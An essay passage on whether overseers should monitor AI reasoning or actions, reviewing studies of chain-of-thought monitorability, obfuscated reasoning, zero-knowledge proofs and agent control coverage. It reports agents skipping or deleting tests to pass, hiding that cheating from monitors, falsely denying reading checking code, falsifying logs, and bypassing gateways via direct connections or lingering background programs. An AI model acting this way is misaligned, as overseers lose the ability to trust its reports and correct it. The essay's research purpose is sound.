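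The researchers counted the cheats by searching the agent's code for telltale text. That search is an action-level check, and it worked better than either monitor for these two cheats, but somebody had to know what to search for. The monitor that read the reasoning flagged the test-skipping before the human team noticed it, so its main advantage may be finding kinds of cheating that nobody has listed yet.

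The second experiment used the monitor to train an agent. The researchers gave a less advanced model the ability to edit the unit tests, although the instructions forbade this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed only because of such edits. This time the monitor read only the reasoning. An agent trained without any penalty cheated more and more, but it wrote openly about this, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case.

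Another agent earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. It cheated less than the unpenalised agent and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor detected almost none of it. OpenAI published an example from each agent. The unpenalised agent wrote that it would skip all the tests and then did so, while the penalised agent wrote at length about where a bug might be and then deleted the check that its code was failing.

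Early in training, the penalty seemed only to help. About a quarter of the way through, undetected cheating began to rise quickly. The researchers could see this because they measured cheating separately. A developer without that measurement would see the alarms stop and might conclude that the agent had improved.

The experiment doesn't show that the cheating had become undetectable. Baker and colleagues point out that such simple cheats worked only because the monitor couldn't see the agent's actions, and that an agent may need to reason openly to carry out more complicated ones. But if a government trained the vaccine researcher to stop breaking the thought rule and the flags stopped, it would face the same uncertainty about whether the training had removed a plot or only the researcher's description of it.

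### Acting on reasoning without training on it

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter. An agent produced up to 32 answers to each task, and the monitor discarded any answer whose reasoning it flagged. Midway through training, the agent trained without a penalty often failed to produce any acceptable answer. Filtering made this agent much less useful, but the agent's reasoning still revealed the cheating, so the developers knew there was a problem to fix.

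Fixing the problems that a monitor finds by reading reasoning can still leave it catching a smaller share of the cheating that remains. During the first experiment, the researchers used the monitor's alarms to find and close loopholes in the tests. If developers close only the loopholes that a monitor notices, the ones it misses remain. Suppose a monitor catches 950 of 1,000 cheats, and repairs prevent 90% of those from happening again. That leaves 95 cheats that the monitor can catch and 50 that it can't, so its true positive rate falls from 95% to 66%. Further training could then reinforce the cheats it misses. Baker and colleagues hadn't seen this effect, but they consider it possible.

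Something similar could happen in a society of digital minds. If a government deleted minds with suspicious reasoning and let the others copy themselves, the minds that wrote down less of their reasoning would leave more copies. After enough generations, this would amount to training against reasoning, even if nobody intended it. An inquiry or a blocked order wouldn't have this effect unless it influenced which minds survived.

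### Penalties on outputs that change the reasoning

Training a system on its outputs can also change its reasoning, so checking only actions and outputs may not avoid the problem. The 2025 research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In a puzzle about which objects set off a detector, the researchers penalised the model for using the word "detector" in its final output. In some runs, the word also disappeared from the reasoning, which they had never penalised.

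In another experiment, which was closer to real cheating, the model had to measure the largest island on a grid and submit the answer to a checking program. The researchers had altered the answer stored in the program, so the model could succeed only by looking it up in the code or changing the program. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the reasoning, but the model kept looking up the stored value and now usually called it the "answer".

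Swapping one word for another hides very little, so the researchers also tried a broader penalty. A second AI model, which saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its commands, judged whether the agent's explanations mentioned reading the checking program. The agent's reasoning also mentioned it less often under this penalty. In most runs, the agent claimed in its output that it couldn't see the checking program's code, although it read the code in the same turn. The agent passed 82.6% of the tasks with this penalty and 93.8% without it. In a run four times as long, it passed 87% and mentioned the code even less.

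The researchers suggest two ways that training a model to produce innocent-looking outputs could also make its reasoning look innocent. First, the same network writes both, so it may learn to make everything it writes look innocent. Second, the output depends on the reasoning before it, so innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking output more likely, and training reinforces that reasoning.

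The formula for a training step shows how this reinforcement works. Let *t* be the reward for completing the task and *p* the penalty on the output, written as a negative number. Let *u* be the adjustment to the network that would make the same reasoning more likely next time, and *v* the adjustment that would do this for the output. In simplified form,

change to the network = (*t* + *p*)(*u* + *v*).

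Multiplying this out gives a term *pu*, through which a penalty on the output changes the reasoning. One of the researchers proposes deleting that term. They also tried having one model write the reasoning and another write the output, so that the two wouldn't share a network. This sometimes kept the word "detector" in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot.

These toy experiments used a small model and a form of cheating that needed little thought, and the agent had no honest way to succeed. Readers of the note also pointed out that a small model may hardly distinguish its reasoning from its output, so the effect could be weaker in larger models. The experiments didn't show a model disguising reasoning that a task requires, which is much harder than leaving out a word.

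Even so, the result complicates the action-only view. Training the vaccine researcher until it never writes a forbidden output might change how it thinks, even if nobody reads its thoughts, whereas a gate that blocks its unlicensed order doesn't change the researcher. Anyone who wants to protect private thought therefore has a reason to prefer gates to training.

### Keeping reasoning away from the graders

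OpenAI has committed to not training its frontier models directly on their reasoning. This is difficult because other AI models often grade a model's work during reinforcement learning, and a grader that receives the full transcript also receives the reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects harder to measure.

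Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* is an outside assessment of OpenAI's evidence. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs on individual tasks. OpenAI showed that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added.

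The remaining concern is that grading may have suppressed rare disclosures. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be only 15 runs in a million, but training on this scale could still teach the model to stop mentioning it, without changing the general score. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed something of this kind. A regulator of digital minds would have the same difficulty, because the thoughts that matter most would be too rare to affect an average score.

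Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward system. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. The Redwood reviewer who examined the OpenAI case suspects that the way training on outputs influences reasoning may matter more than these small accidents. If so, keeping reasoning away from graders isn't enough to keep it informative.

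### How far models can control their reasoning

Reasoning would also become less useful as evidence if a model could control what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on problems with an added instruction about their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding a certain word. It used the ability to follow these instructions as a stand-in for the ability to hide a bad intention. No current frontier model complied in more than 15.4% of cases. The models often noticed that they were breaking the instruction but continued to do so.

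The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the same models complied 37.8% to 69.3% of the time when the instruction applied to their final output. It also gives a higher reasoning figure, 36.1%, for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models controlled their reasoning slightly better when researchers told them they were being monitored, and worse when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, which suggests that further training might keep reasoning hard to control.

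OpenAI saw the opposite with Astra, whose control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares reasoning traces of similar length, because long ones are harder to control. The first row of the table covers traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. The other rows come from tests by UK AISI.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
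|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (UK AISI) | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning (UK AISI) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked a history question and told the models to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly. The last row of the table suggests how it could do this, although UK AISI warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

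Astra's reasoning also revealed less than Sol's when nobody had asked it to hide anything. OpenAI used evaluations it had introduced in December 2025 and found that most of the difference came from shorter reasoning, including more traces that were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed for longer traces of equal length, but it remained in two of the tests. In those tests, a change in the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the change.

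Monitors given only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while those given everything, including the reasoning, generally did worse. This narrowed the advantage of reading the reasoning, but monitors with access to it still did substantially better overall in these tests.

OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning in training, so a penalty like the one in Baker and colleagues' experiment doesn't explain the decline. It is still looking for the cause. Astra's control grew along with its ability to work without written reasoning, which suggests that reasoning could become less informative simply because models improve. If later models show a similar decline, OpenAI expects to soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring. It is considering other methods, including monitors that read internal activations.

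OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning needed for a task in unrelated text. Evasion may therefore be a risk mainly for misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. An AI vaccine researcher would still leave evidence if it needed months of written work to plan an outbreak, but it might leave none if it only had to approve a flawed design.

### Necessary reasoning that leaves something out

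Korbak and colleagues argue for reading the trace on the grounds that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a trace can be necessary for an answer and still omit an important influence on it. In one test, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it.

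They then removed one fact at a time and had the model answer the same question many times. Let *p*₁ be the share of correct answers when the fact is present and *p*₀ the share when it is absent. The fact must have influenced at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the correct answers. If a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, sex influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. The formula can't identify which ones, but the reasoning should mention sex as a reason at least that often.

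For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning. An entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24% of them. The reasoning almost never gave either fact as a reason.

One possible explanation is that the model needs written steps to interpret the laboratory results and then takes the patient's sex into account at the end, without mentioning it. To test this, the researchers added the missing fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. Sex then had about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine entry about 14%. Most of the influence apparently came earlier, perhaps by slightly biasing many steps about other things.

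A harmful motive could work in the same way. The vaccine researcher would have to write out its reasoning about the design, but the motive might bias one choice after another towards a delayed flaw without being a separate step in that reasoning. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when a model must spend many consecutive steps on what an inspector is looking for. Working out how to get material past a gate might take such steps. They haven't tested this prediction, and their experiments used harmless influences and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

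Looped models, which run the same layers several times, could need even fewer written steps. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered reports that Astra has such a design. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the use of this design and that the reports were causing undue alarm. OpenAI is quite confident that no change in architecture explains Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

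*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* only partly supports the concern. The researchers gave a small looped model the correct answer, presented as a user's guess, and told it not to reveal in its reasoning that it had used the guess. Increasing the loops from four to eight lowered the monitorability score from 78% to 42% on logic problems and from 41% to 24% on science problems, but scores stayed fairly stable on five of the eight tasks. Looped models also weren't consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

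### What surveillance did to Wikipedia's readers

People sometimes change their behaviour when they learn that somebody may be watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a very large scale. In a 2016 article, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined how often people read 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. Views dropped immediately, and the longer-term trend turned downwards. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so most of the people who stopped reading the articles were presumably innocent.

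This somewhat supports the worry that the U.S. Supreme Court called "too speculative" in the hate-crime case. A vaccine researcher that knew about a check might avoid working out how an outbreak could begin, and so fail to prevent one. The check could even look better because fewer innocent computations would match the thought rule.

The comparison is limited because Penney measured what people looked up, not what they thought. A reader who avoided an article on terrorism could still think about terrorism in private. A digital mind whose reasoning is inspected could do so only by moving its thinking into internal states that the inspectors can't interpret. Today's models already do some of their thinking in such states, for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

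The causes may also differ. Wikipedia's readers presumably reacted because they knew about the surveillance and worried about it. The agent that Baker and colleagues penalised didn't need to know about the monitor, because training favoured any reasoning that didn't set it off. Knowing about a monitor can affect AI models too. OpenAI found that just telling Astra about one sometimes led it to write much less reasoning. That resembles a chilling effect, but it isn't evidence that Astra was afraid.

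Checking reasoning secretly, much as the NSA monitored communications before June 2013, could keep it informative. Secrecy would be hard to maintain, since developers publish accounts of their monitoring and later models can learn from them. It would also be hard to justify if digital minds had a right not to reveal their thoughts. A government could instead promise to penalize only acts, as the third view proposes. A digital mind that believed the promise would have less reason to hide its thoughts, but the promise would help little if developers also trained the mind on reasoning that inspectors had flagged.

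## What can be proved about actions and about thoughts without disclosing them

A digital mind might be able to prove that it followed a rule without showing anyone its reasoning. With a zero-knowledge proof, the vaccine researcher could in principle convince a regulator that it had no forbidden thought while keeping its thoughts secret. This works only if a program can recognise a forbidden thought, and it puts an innocent mind that can't produce the proof in a difficult position.

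### How the proof works

To prove that one day's reasoning trace obeys the thought rule, the researcher first makes a commitment, which is a short digital fingerprint of the trace. As Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a prover can't change the data after committing to it, but can later reveal chosen parts and prove that they match the fingerprint.

Somebody also has to write the rule as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications. This is easy for rules about numbers. In an example from *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), an agent may write data to a log only if its clearance level is at least as high as the data's classification:

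clearance − classification ≥ 0.

An agent can prove that a clearance is high enough for a given classification without revealing the private data or the internal logic behind the action. It could prove in the same way that a licence had not expired by the order date.

The thought rule has no such formula, so the circuit has to contain a classifier, *F*. Most of a neural network consists of multiplications and additions anyway. For the other functions, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance. If *t* is the trace and *c* its fingerprint, the researcher has to prove this statement:

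I know a trace *t* such that commit(*t*) = *c* and *F*(*t*) = "no".

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes three programs that do the rest of the work. The first turns the circuit into two public keys. The researcher runs the second, which makes the proof from one key, the public fingerprint and the secret trace. The regulator runs the third, which uses the other key to accept or reject the proof without receiving the trace.

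A short proof can cover billions of steps because many claims about a neural network can be reduced to the value of one very large sum. In a method called sumcheck, the verifier sends random challenges, and each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a billion terms takes thirty rounds. A cheating prover would almost certainly fail because it would have to guess the challenges in advance.

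### A valid proof of a wrong verdict

The proof shows only what the classifier's output was, so if the classifier recognised 90% of violators, one violator in ten could obtain a valid proof of innocence. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) similarly points out that an AI model can correctly compute a false answer, which then passes verification. The rule would still be too broad even with a perfect classifier, so the vaccine researcher couldn't produce a proof on any ordinary working day.

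*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that a certificate doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the software which turned it into a circuit had no bugs. Xia and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in a reworked version of one prover. The code didn't tie the model's weights to the claim, so the proof would still pass if somebody altered them.

Secrecy could make the classifier easier to fool. Because nobody else may see the trace, only the researcher can run the classifier. A researcher that was plotting something could reword its plan in private until the classifier returned "no", and then commit only to the final version. If an inspector ran the classifier instead, the inspector would see the failed attempts.

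A proof about a trace also doesn't show that the trace contains all the mind's reasoning. The researcher could commit to a harmless trace and do its real reasoning elsewhere. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recall that Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. To rule out a false trace, the researcher would have to prove that its own network wrote it, and even that proof wouldn't reveal a plan that stayed in the network's activations. The regulator would also need to know that the committed network was the researcher's mind. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a company keeps a model's structure and size but chooses weights that reduce it to a much smaller model, and the proof still passes.

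### Why simple rules are so much cheaper

A neural network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token it reads. The table below assumes a classifier with one billion parameters and a session with 100,000 tokens of reasoning and fifty tool calls totalling 10,000 tokens. A simple rule, such as comparing an order with a licence, takes 10,000 operations per call.

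| What the proof covers | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, judged by the classifier | 2 × 10⁹ × 100,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Tool calls, judged by the same classifier | 2 × 10⁹ × 10,000 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Tool calls, tested by simple rules | 50 × 10,000 | 5 × 10⁵ |

Checking the tool calls instead of the reasoning reduces the work by a factor of ten, and replacing the classifier with simple rules reduces it by a further factor of 40 million. An action-level rule that needs a classifier, such as a ban on reports that would help an attacker, therefore loses nearly all of the advantage. A simple rule about thoughts would also take little work to check. The researcher could prove that its trace never contained a particular word, but a researcher that was plotting could use a different word.

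The 10,000 operations are an assumption, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) gives figures of a similar size for a real circuit. Its test of whether two texts match needs about 19,000 constraints (the equations that make up a circuit) for 1,000 characters and about 73,000 for 4,000. A circuit containing a transformer needs around ten billion. Proving that the tool calls match their fingerprint would add work, but even if it made the simple rules take a hundred times as much work to prove, the classifier's verdict on the reasoning would still take four million times as much as the rules.

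Xia and colleagues' measurements give a rough idea of how long these operations take. They ran zkLLM, a prover for large language models, on one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens. The proof took 47.8 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), 249 times as long as running the layer. At that rate, proving all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. zkLLM's developers report a faster time of about 13 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model.

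If proving time grows in proportion to the number of operations, a proof about the researcher's 100,000 tokens would take between fifty minutes and three hours. The society in the earlier example, with a billion sessions a year, would need between 100,000 and 340,000 GPUs running continuously. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost roughly $2 billion to $6 billion a year. That is far more than the $50 million the society spent on false alarms, but a small fraction of the $3 trillion it would lose in three catastrophes. Someone persuaded by the argument from stakes could still want the proofs.

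These times assume that the classifier reads the trace in pieces of about 2,000 tokens. It could therefore read a plan in one piece and miss a later page where the researcher rejects that plan. Longer pieces would take longer to process, because part of the work grows with the square of a piece's length.

Proving that the researcher's own network wrote the trace would be much harder. If that network had a trillion parameters, the work would be a thousand times greater, and one session would occupy a GPU for one to four months.

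### Faster methods and what they give up

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, called proofs of inference, as still requiring research and development, a category that corresponds to roughly five to ten years of work. None of the four large providers in the September 2026 survey sold such proofs, and the overhead for the most advanced models was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, with the more cautious rating chosen when sources disagree.

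One company, Attestable, claims to be much further ahead, and reports proving a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on a single GPU. At that speed, a proof about 100,000 tokens would take roughly half an hour, even with a classifier 31 times as large as the one in the table. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable labels these benchmarks alpha. By 12 August 2026 the company had published nothing that would let outsiders repeat them, and it hadn't named its proof system. Until somebody repeats them, it seems safer to rely on *VET Your Agent* (2025), which concludes that succinct proofs suit local tools and smaller models inside an agent, but not the billion-parameter model at its core.

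Other methods are faster because they offer a weaker guarantee:

| Method | Where the saving comes from | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling parts of the computation | The verifier checks a few values | An exact guarantee and some secrecy |
| Trusted hardware | A sealed part of a chip runs the classifier and vouches for the result | Independence from the chip's maker |
| Running the computation on several machines | Nobody investigates unless the results differ | Secrecy from the other operators, at least one of whom must be honest |
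| Fingerprints of internal activity | The verifier compares short summaries | Cryptographic certainty |
| Committing now and proving on request | Most sessions never need a proof | Any check on those sessions |

The sampling method comes from Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The prover commits to every activation in the network. The verifier picks a random output neuron and recalculates its value from the neurons that feed into it. It then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. The researchers considered checking isolated neurons, but a false computation often differs from the true one only in the late layers, so most of those checks would pass.

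Following whole paths cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments, it always detected when a prover had used a substantially different model, and several more targeted attacks also failed. But these are experimental results, so a cleverer forgery might still pass. The opened values also reveal information. In the vaccine researcher's case, they would show fragments of how the classifier had processed the researcher's private thoughts.

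Sampling works best against somebody who cheats often. In an invented case where one check catches a clever forgery 10% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of *n* forgeries is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^*n*.

After fifty forgeries, the chance of detecting at least one is above 99%. But a mind that needed only one false proof before an irreversible act would go undetected nine times out of ten.

Committing now and proving on request better fits the view that reasoning is only evidence. The researcher would fingerprint its trace every day but prove something about it only if an order was flagged. Scaramuzza and colleagues also conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are worth their overhead for audits on demand. In the earlier example, the action check raised about 4,000 alarms in a million computations. If the reasoning behind each flagged order was 2,000 tokens long, each proof would take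 between one and four minutes. The total would be at most about 230 GPU-hours, compared with at least 800,000 for proofs about all the reasoning.

### Actions missing from the record

A proof about actions can be valid and take little compute, yet still miss a violation. It covers only the actions in the committed record, but the rule applies to every action the computation took. For example, a computation could prove that it had a licence for fifty recorded orders and place a fifty-first through a channel that nobody records. Numbering the entries would reveal a deleted order, but not one that was never recorded.

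*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) calls a related problem the "source-integrity gap". Its proofs assume that the values an agent commits to are correct. But some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own action logs, and a proof about a false log would still pass. Signatures can help, and Ansari reports that two of the four providers already sign records of their models' tool calls or reasoning. However, outsiders can't verify those signatures for themselves.

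In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) studied how many of an agent's actions different controls can reach. They list fifteen routes by which an agent can act. A gateway between the agent and its outside tools can read the full content of each request that passes through it, but the agent's code can avoid the gateway by opening a network connection directly. Several routes bypass every control except one in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so combining the other controls doesn't help. On one of these routes, the agent starts a background program that keeps acting after the original command has finished.

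A control in the kernel could reach nearly every route, but it detects only low-level events, such as a file opening or a connection to an address. It might show that the researcher's computer had contacted a supplier, but not what the researcher ordered or whether a licence covered it. The kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested also missed every tool call, because it wasn't set up to monitor that channel. They tested only four of the fifteen routes and worked out the coverage of the others from the designs. They also point out that a control can reach an action and still produce the wrong verdict on it.

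Blocking the extra routes is more promising than recording them all. In Toyoda and colleagues' tests, a network filter stopped the agent's direct connections, and a separate sensor confirmed this. A regulator could run the researcher on sealed hardware with a single exit, where a device signs and numbers everything that leaves. The proof would then cover the device's record instead of the researcher's own log. Inspectors would still have to trust the device and make sure there was no second exit, which cryptography can't do for them.

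Some rules can be enforced without a complete record, because the recipient of an action can demand a proof. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes proofs that tie an agent's identity to one request, its context and the policy it satisfies, without revealing private details. A supplier could refuse to ship listed material without such a proof, whichever channel the order came through, and a seller of computing power could do the same. Requiring a proof wouldn't work for a dangerous report sent to an accomplice, who has no reason to ask for one.

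### What a missing proof reveals

*Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the formal definition of zero knowledge. For every true statement, a program that knows only the public information must be able to imitate the exchange between prover and verifier so well that nobody can tell the imitation from the real one. The verifier therefore learns nothing from the real exchange except that the statement is true. This guarantee does not cover false statements. The prover has no valid proof of a false statement, and failing to provide one may reveal that the statement is false.

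Nobody seems to have studied what this would mean for digital minds, so the following argument relies on the definition. Suppose every mind has to prove each day that it had no forbidden thought. The vaccine researcher can't, so the regulator learns that the researcher's reasoning probably described a way to cause mass death. The regulator doesn't learn what the method was, or that the researcher was trying to prevent those deaths.

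A missing proof would be weak evidence of guilt. In the earlier example where 2% of innocent computations contained a matching thought, only about one in 2,000 of the minds without a proof would be guilty, even with a perfect classifier. If another 5% of the innocent minds refused on principle, the figure would be about one in 6,900. But minds that can easily prove their innocence have an incentive to do so, and each one that stops refusing makes the remaining refusers look more suspicious.

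To clear itself, the researcher would have to show why it had the thought. A commitment would let it open only the matching steps, but its purpose may be clear only from the rest of the trace, so it might have to disclose much more. Letting it choose which passages to disclose would also let a plotter choose flattering ones. The researcher could instead prove that a second classifier had judged its purpose to be preventive, but that classifier could be wrong too. A plotter whose wording fooled the classifier would disclose nothing, while an innocent mind caught by an overbroad rule might have to disclose its thoughts to clear itself.

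Zero-knowledge proofs also don't limit how many questions a government may ask. Each proof answers one yes-or-no question, and twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. A government could ask whether a mind had thought about leaving its employer or joining a banned party, and learn the answer without reading its reasoning. Someone who believes in a right not to reveal one's thoughts would presumably object to this as much as to an inspector reading them.

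Technical limits on who can check a proof would help somewhat. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* uses proofs that only one chosen auditor can verify. Anyone else could mistake them for fakes, so an employer who demanded one would learn nothing from it. The auditor would still know which minds had failed, and a leak of that information could harm them all.

The government would also have to decide what happens to a mind that refuses to prove things about its thoughts. If refusal leads to an investigation, innocent minds must either provide the proof or have someone read their thoughts, but if refusal has no consequences, a plotter can refuse too. Proofs about particular actions largely avoid this problem. If the researcher can't or won't prove that its order is licensed, the supplier keeps the material, and nobody has to judge what the researcher was thinking.
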